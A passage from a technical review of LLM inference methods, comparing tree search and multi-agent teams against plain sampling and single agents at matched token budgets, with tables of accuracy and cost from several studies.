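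Sakana AI tested the method on 120 tasks from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. The models wrote the rule as Python code, which was scored by how many of the examples it reproduced. With up to 250 calls per task, repeated sampling from OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of tasks, and AB-MCTS with the same model found one for 27.5%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised this to over 30%.

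These figures measure coverage. When a simple rule chose two answers to submit, as the official contest requires, the three-model search solved 19.2%. Sakana AI gives the two-answer figure only for that search, so the gain from adding models may disappear once two answers are selected. Coverage also rose by only three tasks, from 33 (27.5%) to 36 (30%).

The search trees give more direct evidence of cooperation. On one task that no model solved alone, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program and DeepSeek-R1 refined it into a correct one. A system that only routes each problem to the best model could not have solved this task. DeepSeek-R1 was not especially strong alone on these puzzles, but adding it increased the number of tasks solved.

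### Choosing models from past successes

AB-MCTS starts every problem knowing nothing about which model suits it. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support*, keep a record for each model of the steps that led to success on earlier tasks. At each node, the system compares the steps taken so far with every model's record. If μⱼ is the similarity of the closest match for model j, it calls that model with probability

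P(j) = exp(μⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(μₖ / T),

where T controls how strongly the system favours the best match. With similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the first model gets 84% of the calls at T = 0.1 but only 39% at T = 1. The chosen model also sees the matching past example in its prompt.

The system estimates a new node's value from two sources. A randomly chosen model rates whether the steps so far are sound, and the memory shows how often similar steps led to success. The source whose scores vary more among sibling nodes gets more weight. If the standard deviations are 0.3 for the model's rating and 0.1 for the memory, the rating counts for 75%. This favours the source that distinguishes more sharply between nodes, but noise can also make scores vary.

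The table shows success rates in percent with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Configuration | Game of 24 | WebShop | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 | 33 | 66 |
| Best pair of models | 24 | 51 | 83 |
| Three models, random choice | 31 | 48 | 85 |
| Three models, no memory | 34 | 51 | 80 |
| Three models, no tree search | 2 | 23 | 47 |
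| Full system | 36 | 57 | 90 |

On Game of 24, choosing at random among three models instead of using one added 22 points, and choosing by past success added another 5, so the mixture mattered more than the method of choosing. The memory helped most on WebShop and HumanEval, but storing failures alongside successes made the results worse on all three tasks.

Weak models could still be useful partners. On its own, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on only 2% of WebShop tasks, but pairing it with Qwen2.5-7B raised the success rate from 33% for Qwen alone to 48%. One possible reason is that a single model judges every step it proposes, while in a pair the other model often does the judging.

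Tree search was essential here, unlike in MASTER. Without it, the same three models solved 2% of Game of 24 puzzles instead of 36%. However, a single path also uses far fewer calls, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tree from that of a larger budget. The memory also requires the system to find out after each task whether it succeeded. Unit tests and arithmetic can show this, but HotpotQA would again require the answer key.

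### Where the roles enter

The systems assign different parts of the search to agents, and some leave a part to an ordinary program.

| System | Generating | Evaluating during search | Validating finished answers | Aggregating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haji and colleagues | Several Reasoners, each with its own tree | A scoring agent in each tree | The Thought Validator | A vote among accepted chains |
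| MASTER | One agent per node, all the same model | A fact check, then a score with a confidence level | A call that accepts or rejects each final answer | None; the first accepted answer wins |
| Mixture-of-Search-Agents | Four models write sub-questions and answers | Agreement among final answers | None | Four models combine answers at every step, followed by a vote |
| Multi-model AB-MCTS | A model chosen by its scores on the current problem | A program that runs tests or examples | None beyond the same tests | None; a rule picks from the highest-scoring answers |
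| Task-Aware LLM Council | A model chosen by its past successes | A randomly chosen model and the memory | None | None |

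## What tree search costs and when the extra tokens pay

A single tree in Haji and colleagues' system used 16 to 31 times as many tokens as one chain of thought. Counting the calls in a breadth-first search shows where such totals come from. Suppose the search has depth T and beam width b, one call proposes m candidates for a state, and the evaluator scores each candidate v times. Expanding a state then takes one proposal call and vm evaluation calls. The first level expands only the bare problem, and each of the other T − 1 levels expands at most b states, so the number of calls is at most

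(1 + b(T − 1)) · (1 + vm).

For Game of 24, Yao and colleagues used three steps (T = 3), a beam width of 5 (b = 5) and three evaluations per candidate (v = 3). If each proposal call returns eight candidates, the search makes at most 275 calls, of which 11 are proposals and 264 are evaluations. With a beam width of 1, the maximum is 75. Widening the beam from 1 to 5 raised the share of puzzles solved from 45% to 74% and took up to 3.7 times as many calls.

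The actual number of calls is lower if the program reuses scores for duplicate states, and one higher if it writes the final answer in a separate call. If the program samples its m candidates separately instead of generating them as one list, the 1 in the second bracket becomes m, and the example takes 352 calls.

### From calls to a bill

An evaluation call produces little output, but its prompt must include the instructions, the worked examples and the state. Suppose the average prompt has 300 tokens and the average reply has 20. The 275 calls then use 82,500 input tokens and 5,500 output tokens. If an input token costs half as much as an output token, input makes up 88% of the cost. Most published comparisons count only output tokens, which favours methods that make many short calls.

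If the first 250 tokens of every prompt are identical, caching them leaves only about 14,000 tokens of new input. This works only if the designer puts the fixed text first and the changing state last, and the user saves money only if the provider charges less for cached text.

Calls in the same round can run in parallel, so with enough hardware, 275 calls in six rounds take about as long as six slow calls. Ordinary MCTS, however, needs each score before it can select the next node. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one MCTS setup with Qwen3-32B took an average of 50 minutes per problem on MATH-500, while beam search, a breadth-first search with a fixed beam width, took under five.

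### The 2023 prices

Yao and colleagues published these averages per Game of 24 puzzle:

| Method | Output tokens | Input tokens | Cost | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% |
| Tree search, beam width 5 | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% |

The two best-of-100 rows are oracle figures, a fair baseline on this task.

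The printed price of the tree search does not match its token counts. Rates of $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens and $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens reproduce the prices in the other two rows to within a cent, as well as all three prices that Yao and colleagues give for their writing task. At those rates, the tree search would cost 5.5 × $0.06 + 1.4 × $0.03 = $0.37, half the printed price.

The input count is more likely to be wrong. Spread over 275 calls, 1,400 tokens would average about five per prompt. Even if the three evaluations of a state share one prompt, the 99 prompts would average about 14 tokens each, too few for instructions and examples. About 14,000 input tokens would give $0.74, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

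The tree search cost 57% more than the 100 chains if the printed price is right, but 21% less if the token counts are right. It solved about 50% more puzzles, so on this task it was worth its cost either way.

The case for tree search is weaker on the writing task. Tree search cost $0.32 per passage, compared with $0.07 for a single chain, and raised the average coherence rating given by GPT-4 from 6.93 to 7.56 out of 10. But when GPT-4 revised a direct answer up to five times, the rating reached 7.67.

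### Search against sampling on mathematics

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, compared sampling and search with the same generator and trained scorer on each test set. The generators were small fine-tuned models, Llama 3 8B for GSM8K and Mistral 7B for MATH-500. Best-first search, one of the methods in the table, always extends the highest-scoring unexplored state in the tree.

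| Method | GSM8K, % | Output tokens | MATH-500, % | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 75.3 | 830 | 34.0 | 2,440 |
| Best-of-N | 81.9 | 830 | 35.2 | 2,440 |
| Vote weighted by scores | 81.7 | 830 | 37.2 | 2,440 |
| Beam search | 82.8 | 1,550 | 37.8 | 6,500 |
| Best-first search | 82.4 | 2,470 | 38.2 | 6,510 |
| MCTS | 83.8 | 10,700 | 37.4 | 59,000 |

On GSM8K, MCTS scored 8.5 points above self-consistency, but best-of-N gained 6.6 of those points just by using the scorer. MCTS generated 13 times as many tokens to gain the remaining 1.9 points. On MATH-500, it used 24 times as many tokens as the weighted vote and answered one more of the 500 questions correctly. Search can use fewer tokens than this. A version of the A* algorithm that limits how often it expands each state scored 81.8% on GSM8K with 550 tokens, matching best-of-N's score with a third fewer tokens.

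These methods used different numbers of tokens. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) gave every method the same limit of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem. Each method returned the answer that a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored highest, so repeated sampling in this test is best-of-N. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three budgets.

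| Model and test | One answer | Repeated sampling | MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hardest MATH-500 level | 22.4 | 42.7 | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hardest MATH-500 level | 49.3 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, hardest MATH-500 level | 73.1 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
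| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

Ordinary MCTS scored below repeated sampling in five of the six rows. Miyamoto and colleagues' budget-guided MCTS multiplies the exploration bonus by the fraction of the budget that remains, so the bonus falls to a quarter once 15,000 of 20,000 tokens are spent. It also adds a growing reward for depth, so that late in the search it finishes promising solutions instead of starting new ones. It beat repeated sampling in every row, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. On the 60 AIME problems, 3.9 points is between two and three problems.

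The count leaves out input tokens and the reward model's computation. The reward model scores every step of a tree but only the finished answers in repeated sampling, so a full count would reduce or reverse the search's advantage.

Search had a much larger lead on physics problems. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 14.7% with repeated sampling and 23.7% with ordinary MCTS. But no reward model for partial physics solutions was available, so Miyamoto and colleagues scored each partial solution by completing it five times and comparing the results with the reference answer. The search therefore relied on reference answers, which a user would not have for a new problem.

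*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for search. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets of mathematics, code and logic, and the brackets show generated tokens relative to best-of-N. The Llama model was tested on easier sets than the Qwen models were.

| Model | Best-of-N | Beam search | MCTS | Width-limited search |
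|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 (100%) | 56.9 (69%) | 56.1 (430%) | 62.4 (141%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.7 (100%) | 34.4 (125%) | 35.0 (281%) | 38.4 (84%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8 (100%) | 40.7 (132%) | 41.2 (317%) | 45.7 (82%) |

MCTS gained two to four points using about three to four times the tokens, while beam search gained nearly as much with far fewer tokens. Width-limited search, the proposed method, allows at most W unfinished states at each depth and expands only states at or beyond the deepest full level. Without this limit, a tree with four branches per state has over a million states at depth 10. With W = 4, a depth limit of 10 and 8 finished answers, the search generates at most 4 × 10 + 8 = 48 states. This limit means the search can backtrack only as far as the deepest full level, unless the program deletes a finished branch to make room. The token counts again cover only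 the generator, although the Qwen models also judged each of their own steps.

Having a model judge its own answers can be a poor use of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested best-of-N on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that verified their own answers. With the same number of tokens, self-consistency scored 2.4 to 14.1 points higher across all six settings, though three of the gaps were not statistically significant. Tree search has the same problem when a small model scores its own partial solutions, so it needs to beat self-consistency, which takes a majority vote and uses no tokens on scoring.

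### When more search lowers accuracy

A larger budget can make a search worse. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaZero-style MCTS with a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and a trained value model. They call their own version ReSCALE. The table gives accuracy in percent and tokens per problem.

| Budget | GSM8K tokens | Standard | ReSCALE | Game of 24 tokens | Standard | ReSCALE |
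|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0 | 55.1 | 200–2,000 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6 | 58.4 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

Best-of-32, with the same value model choosing the answer, scored 53.4% on GSM8K with 3,500 tokens and 54.1% on Game of 24 with 2,500. The small-budget searches scored higher with fewer tokens, which is good evidence for search with this model. Best-of-32 would have done better on Game of 24 if code had checked the answers. But on GSM8K, the standard search's accuracy fell to the level of best-of-32 when its budget went from small to large.

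Ugadiarov and colleagues examined trees that ended in wrong answers and found that the search had concentrated most of its visits on a few steps. It then chose the most visited step at the root, even when a less visited one might have been better. ReSCALE compares the root steps more evenly by using sequential halving. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, it runs one simulation on each step and drops the worse half, runs two on each of the remaining four and drops two, then runs four on each of the last two. Replacing this procedure with the standard rule lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in a separate test on GSM8K.

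Visit counts also mislead the search when branches differ only in wording: "3 + 4 = 7" can earn a full exploration bonus after the search has already explored "4 + 3 = 7". Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, work out the cost for a simplified problem with a single choice that the program makes n times. Let strategy c appear in m_c different wordings, and let Δ_c be the average reward lost by choosing it instead of the best strategy. For large n, the total reward lost is about

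2 ln n · Σ m_c/Δ_c

with separate counts, and 2 ln n · Σ 1/Δ_c with one shared count per strategy. If every inferior strategy appears in five wordings, separate counts lose five times as much.

A program can't directly detect which wordings share a strategy, so Zhang and colleagues estimate familiarity from the model's internal activations. Each time a state occurs in training, they pair its activations with a new random list of +1s and −1s, and train a small network to predict the list from the activations. If the same activations have occurred n times, the best prediction is the average of their n lists, and the mean of its squared entries is about 1/n. A value of 0.25 therefore indicates about four visits. Similar activations produce similar predictions, so a visit to one wording also raises the count for related wordings.

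With the same trained model, replacing ordinary visit counts with these estimates raised average accuracy on five mathematics competitions from 63.8% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 29.0% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. In an efficiency test on AIME 2024 and 2025, the searches generated 22% and 42% fewer tokens. Where the saving was 42%, time per answer still rose from 12.05 to 12.83 seconds. The network is frozen when the model answers users' questions, so its counts reflect what the model explored in training rather than what the current search has already tried.

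### Branching less often

Many steps have only one sensible continuation, so *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) checks whether to branch before each expansion. In the simpler version, the model proposes one step and a judge decides whether that step needs alternatives. If it doesn't, the program adds the step to the chain. The other version samples several steps, groups the equivalent ones, and branches only when every group contains fewer than half of the samples.

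The table shows how many of 100 problems the tree-of-thoughts search solved with the simpler version. The MATH-500 problems are ones with numerical answers.

| Generator and test | One chain | Full tree | With check, Llama 3 8B as judge | With check, Qwen3-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 96 | 98 | not tested | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 79 | 87 | not tested | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 68 | 79 | 73 | 77 |
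| Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 | 34 | 39 | 27 | 36 |

With Qwen3-32B in both roles, the check cut total running time by about 78% and the system solved one fewer problem in each test, so most of the branching had been unnecessary. With Llama as the judge, the system solved fewer MATH-500 problems than a single chain did. The judge approved steps that needed alternatives, and the search then had no other branch to return to. Li's abstract gives a 75–85% reduction in running time, but the detailed results for this version range from 40% to 82%. The sampling version was less predictable, and in one setting it generated 81% more tokens than the full tree.

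Huang and colleagues reduce branching without a judge. They found that most continuations sampled from the same state were near-duplicates, with embedding similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical, and that similar next steps tended to lead to similar later reasoning. Their program therefore measures how much the candidate steps differ. When they differ little, it keeps only the best two and generates two continuations from each instead of four.

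With GPT-4o and beam search on MATH-500, this reduced generated tokens from 38,000 to 22,800, while accuracy went from 68% to 67%. The largest saving, about 90%, came from MCTS with Qwen3-32B on the same test, where tokens fell from 134,500 to 14,100 and accuracy went from 88% to 89%. But ordinary beam search with the same model and scoring method reached 86.7% with 10,100 tokens, so much of that saving comes from starting with a search that used far more tokens than it needed. Huang and colleagues compared their searches only with other searches, and Li's only baseline without a tree was a single chain. Neither study shows that a tree search with reduced token use is more accurate than a vote using the same number of tokens.

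### Merging duplicates and stopping early

Wang and colleagues' system, FETCH, merges states with similar embeddings after the model generates them. On GSM8K, merging alone reduced the tokens used by best-first search from 2,470 to 880, and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.6%. For MCTS, token use fell from 10,700 to 3,030. Best-of-N scored 81.9% with 830 tokens, close to the budget of best-first search with merging. The search's 1.7-point lead on 1,319 questions is encouraging but could be partly due to chance. Adding scorers trained to give more stable scores raised the search's accuracy to 85.2%, but they might also have improved best-of-N.

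Merging did far more harm in SSDP, which Mahila and colleagues found ran out of branches, than in FETCH. Unlike SSDP, FETCH keeps the original states in a group and expands them one after another, so a mistaken merge delays a branch but doesn't delete it. FETCH also trains its embedding model on reasoning steps, because the general-purpose model it started from often failed to distinguish between different numbers.

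Width-limited search finishes its solutions one at a time, so Xu and colleagues stop it early once a set number of solutions agree, then return the highest-scoring of those. Early stopping saves tokens on easy problems but has the same weaknesses as majority voting. Plain sampling can use the same rule if it generates its chains in sequence, so a fair comparison would allow both methods to stop early.

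A search can also stop too soon. LiteSearch stops once an answer scores high enough, and in Miyamoto and colleagues' tests it often left part of its budget unused. With Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest MATH-500 problems, its better version averaged 28.1%, compared with 42.7% for repeated sampling.

### Models that already reason at length

Miyamoto and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it used up much of the token budget. If one long chain takes 15,000 tokens, a budget of 30,000 covers two chains and leaves nothing for a tree. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B started at only 22.4% on AIME 2024, which suggests that its reasoning mode was also off.

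Using tokens for long reasoning can improve accuracy more than using them for tree search. With reasoning off and 30,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B solved 35.0% of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems using the best search method. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a model an eighth the size, to reason with a code interpreter. With standard training and no tree search, 55.5% of its individual answers on the same competitions were correct. The interpreter probably accounts for some of the difference, but the difference is much larger than any gain from search in Miyamoto and colleagues' tests on mathematics.

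External tree search (MCTS) raised this model's accuracy further, from 52.0% with direct sampling to 59.7% over five competitions. Before reinforcement learning, the same search had lowered its accuracy from 30.5% to 27.4%. On questions that needed retrieved documents, the search raised a Qwen2.5-7B model's accuracy only from 43.7% to 44.3%.

The comparison with direct sampling did not use equal compute. In the compute test on AIME, ordinary MCTS generated about 1.35 million tokens per problem to produce 16 answers. Sixteen direct samples would take at most 288,000 tokens at the length limit used in training. The tree search also rewarded answers that matched the current majority, so its answers benefited from a vote, while the figure for direct sampling is the average accuracy of single answers. A majority vote among direct samples might have produced much of the gain.

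Token limits can also exaggerate the benefit of search. In *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), a version of Nemotron given extra reasoning training used every token it was allowed, even after the limit was raised to 11,264. The paper attributes both the model's low baseline score and its large improvement with other strategies to its running out of tokens. To measure what an external tree search adds to a reasoning model, a test would have to let each chain finish and compare the search with a vote that uses the same number of tokens. None of these experiments did both.

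## Agent teams against a single model at equal budget

A solver, a critic and a judge make three calls where a single model makes one, and the critic and judge also read what the others wrote. If the team scores higher, the reason may be the division of work or just the extra tokens. A fair test therefore gives the single model the same budget and a sensible way to use it.

### Fifteen times the tokens

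Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a team of agents that searches the web. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test.

The team also used more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens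 to solve the problem".

The 80% figure measures how closely performance tracked token use. It comes from a different test than the 90.2% gain, so it doesn't mean that tokens account for 80% of that gain. Finding out how much of the gain came from dividing the work would require testing a single agent with the team's budget.

However, a single agent might not be able to use that budget. Asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The team succeeded by dividing the task among its subagents. In a blog post about the system, Willison (2025) says the main benefit is getting around the 200,000-token limit on one agent's context. Each subagent has its own context, so the team can read more in total.

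Anthropic's later advice is more cautious. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports Anthropic's guidance that most developers don't need a team, and that teams typically use 3 to 10 times the tokens of a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from duplicated context, coordination messages and handoff summaries. In October 2026, Anthropic told developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

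### Debate against plain sampling

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) ran an early test at matched budgets, measured in calls, total tokens and price. They allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency sampled 20 chains, while debate used six agents over three rounds, for a total of 18 calls. Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own attempt and tries again, used ten attempts and nine critiques. Self-consistency generally beat debate and Reflexion on four of the five test sets and matched them on HotpotQA.

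The first round of a six-agent debate consists of six independent chains, so debate and self-consistency are the same method for the first six calls. After that, debate gained less from each call, and each call used more tokens because the agents read the previous round. The agents' answers also became less varied from round to round, which fits the later experiments on conformity.

Tree of thoughts with GPT-4 on Game of 24 was the only complex method that clearly kept its lead. With GPT-3.5, it fell well behind self-consistency on the same puzzles.

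Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine test sets. Each debate used about six calls per question, while the chain-of-thought baseline used one. No debate method was significantly better than the baseline in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test set. The table averages the GPT-4o-mini results over the seven test sets that allow a majority vote, so it leaves out programming.

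| Method | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.0 |
| One chain of thought | 79.0 |
| Self-consistency | 80.4 |
| Debate as designed by Du and colleagues | 77.7 |
| ChatEval | 78.2 |
| AgentVerse | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 75.4 |
| Multi-Persona | 71.3 |

Part of the gap comes from the prompts. The chain-of-thought baseline included "Let's think step by step", but the agent prompts in Du and colleagues' debate and ChatEval did not. Both methods improved when Zhang and colleagues added it. Debate also did better on some individual tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Du and colleagues' version scored 75.4% and self-consistency 74.0%. AgentVerse scored 85.6% on the programming set HumanEval, against 78.1% for one chain, but it runs the programs its agents write, which gives them information that the single chain lacks.

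Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing models, and their version sends each call at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With this change, Du and colleagues' debate averaged 76.7% over all nine test sets, compared with 72.5% for the average of the two models' single chains of thought. That average is a weak baseline because it includes Llama's lower scores. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0% with one chain of thought, so a user who knew it was the better model would have scored slightly higher with one call to it than with the mixed debate.

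### One agent against five teams

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited thinking tokens instead of calls. They tested three model families: Qwen3 (the 30B model), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 in its Flash and Pro versions. The questions came from FRAMES and from the MuSiQue questions that chain four simple questions together. A single agent received the whole budget in one call, and five kinds of team divided the same budget among their workers:

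- **Sequential.** A planner lists ordered steps, a worker carries out each step and passes on the result, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Subtask-parallel.** A planner lists independent subtasks, workers solve them in parallel, and an aggregator combines the results.
- **Parallel roles.** A solver, a fact extractor, a skeptic and a second solver all work on the full question, and an aggregator combines their outputs.
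- **Debate.** Two agents answer, each criticises the other's answer and writes an improved one, and a judge picks between the candidates.
- **Ensemble.** Several workers answer independently, and a judge picks the best answer.

The table shows average accuracy in percent across the four models and two test sets at each token budget. The "longer thinking" version adds an instruction to list and weigh several interpretations of the question before answering.

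| System | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Single agent, longer thinking | 33.7 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Subtask-parallel | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
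| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

A budget of 100 tokens leaves almost no room for reasoning. At every larger budget, the plain single agent had the highest average, though its lead over the best team shrank from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. It beat all five teams in 21 of the 40 combinations of model, test set and budget above 100 tokens. It beat the sequential team in 35 of the 40, tied in one and lost in four. Tran and Kiela count many of its narrow losses as statistical ties.

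The budget was an upper limit, and the single agent often used far fewer tokens than it allowed. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen working alone used an average of 1,307 on FRAMES and scored 26.3%, while the parallel-roles team used 4,850 and scored 27.1%. The teams therefore caught up at large budgets partly by using more tokens. The single agent's clearest win was with DeepSeek on MuSiQue at the same limit, where it scored 41.7% with 724 tokens, while the best team, debate, scored 36.0% with 2,506.

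The reported confidence intervals are too narrow to show which differences are ties. For Qwen alone on MuSiQue with 2,000 tokens, the interval runs from 26.9% to 27.6%, but sampling 1,175 questions should give a margin of about 2.5 points either way. Comparing the two methods question by question is more reliable. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly only when working alone and 72 only as a sequential team. For Qwen, the numbers were 96 and 60. If the two methods were equally good, a split as uneven as either of these would occur less than 1% of the time.

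The sequential team nearly matches the single agent with some models when tokens are not limited. Tran and Kiela removed the token limit, so the budgets were no longer matched, and ran five Gemini versions on MuSiQue. The single agent led by 3.9 points with Gemini 2 Flash but by only 0.2 or 0.3 with the other four, including Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why Gemini was different

At budgets above 100 tokens, the single agent beat every team in 16 of the 20 settings with open-weight models, but in only 5 of the 20 with Gemini. On FRAMES with a budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% both as a sequential team and in debate. On MuSiQue, debate with the same model beat the plain single agent at all six budgets, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens.

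Tran and Kiela's explanation is that the Gemini budgets were not really equal. The program that ran the open-weight models could cut off their thinking at the limit, whereas Google's API uses the requested budget only as a guide. The API's reported count of thinking tokens also often differs widely from the amount of reasoning text it returns. The table shows both for Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, with the visible tokens estimated from the word count.

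| Budget | System | Tokens reported by the API | Visible tokens | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Single agent | 84 | 197 | 36.8 |
| 100 | Sequential | 281 | 599 | 65.4 |
| 500 | Single agent | 494 | 373 | 60.0 |
| 500 | Sequential | 354 | 620 | 66.0 |
| 10,000 | Single agent | 1,210 | 471 | 69.2 |
| 10,000 | Sequential | 2,152 | 1,319 | 69.1 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the team used almost three times that amount even by the API's count, so its 29-point lead is not an equal-budget result. At 500 tokens, which system reasoned more depends on whether reasoning is measured by the API's count or by the visible text. If the visible text is the better measure, the team had more reasoning to work with because each of its calls produced some.

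More visible reasoning does not fully explain the gap. At 500 tokens on FRAMES, the longer-thinking prompt raised the single agent's visible reasoning to about 450 tokens, yet accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%. Its instruction to look for ambiguities may have wasted tokens on questions that had none. The prompt worked better on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens, where it raised the single agent's accuracy from 41.9% to 45.5% and left debate only 1.5 points ahead.

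### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also argue that a single agent should have the advantage in principle. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, including its reasoning so far, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. The argument has four steps:

1. The team produces M from C, possibly with some randomness. M therefore contains nothing about Y that did not come from C.
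2. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing cannot add information, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.
3. A predictor that has C can always generate M from it and then apply the best rule for predicting Y from M. It can therefore do at least as well as any predictor that has only M.
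4. The lowest achievable error rate from C is thus no higher than the lowest achievable from M, or Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

The mathematics is sound, but it describes an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. In the orange problem, the question alone determines the answer of $6, so an ideal predictor that reads it never makes a mistake. If the last agent in a team also reads the question, the lowest achievable error is zero for both the team and the single model, and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. Tran and Kiela's sequential team gives the question to every worker and to the aggregator. A real model that answers $16 has failed to use the information correctly, even though it had all it needed.

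Chain-of-thought prompting is a counterexample to this argument. It helps real models a great deal, even though the model writes its chain from the question and so adds no information about the answer. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from the chain, but written steps make the remaining computation easier for a real model. A critic's objection could help a solver in the same way.

Factual questions differ slightly because they do not contain the facts needed to answer them, but agents that run on the same model have the same facts in their weights. The argument does not cover agents that look things up, because a web page that a subagent retrieves does not come from the lead agent's context. It therefore does not count against Anthropic's research system, and Tran and Kiela limit their claims to reasoning without tools.

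Information loss can still hurt a real team if an agent's summary omits something the next agent needs. The error analysis for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team wrote the correct answer somewhere in its reasoning and then lost it on 23, or fewer than one in five. It never wrote the correct answer on the other 101, though a lost intermediate fact may have caused some of those failures too. The single agent lost a correct answer on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

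### When the single agent's reasoning is damaged

The theory does predict one way for teams to outperform a single agent. Models often overlook or misread parts of their context, so a single agent may in effect work from a damaged version of C, and the inequality doesn't cover how that version compares with M. As the damage grows, a well-designed team should catch up with the single agent and might overtake it.

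Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen on MuSiQue, using a budget of 1,000 tokens. The model wrote its reasoning, a program damaged the text, and the model then answered from the damaged version. The table gives accuracy in percent at the heaviest level of each kind of damage.

| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 70% deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
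| 70% replaced by a mask symbol | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% replaced by random tokens | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team overtook the single agent when the program masked or replaced most of the reasoning, but not when it deleted text or added distractions. With 30% of the text damaged, the single agent still scored higher in every case. The team's score hardly changed, while the single agent's fell by up to 6 points.

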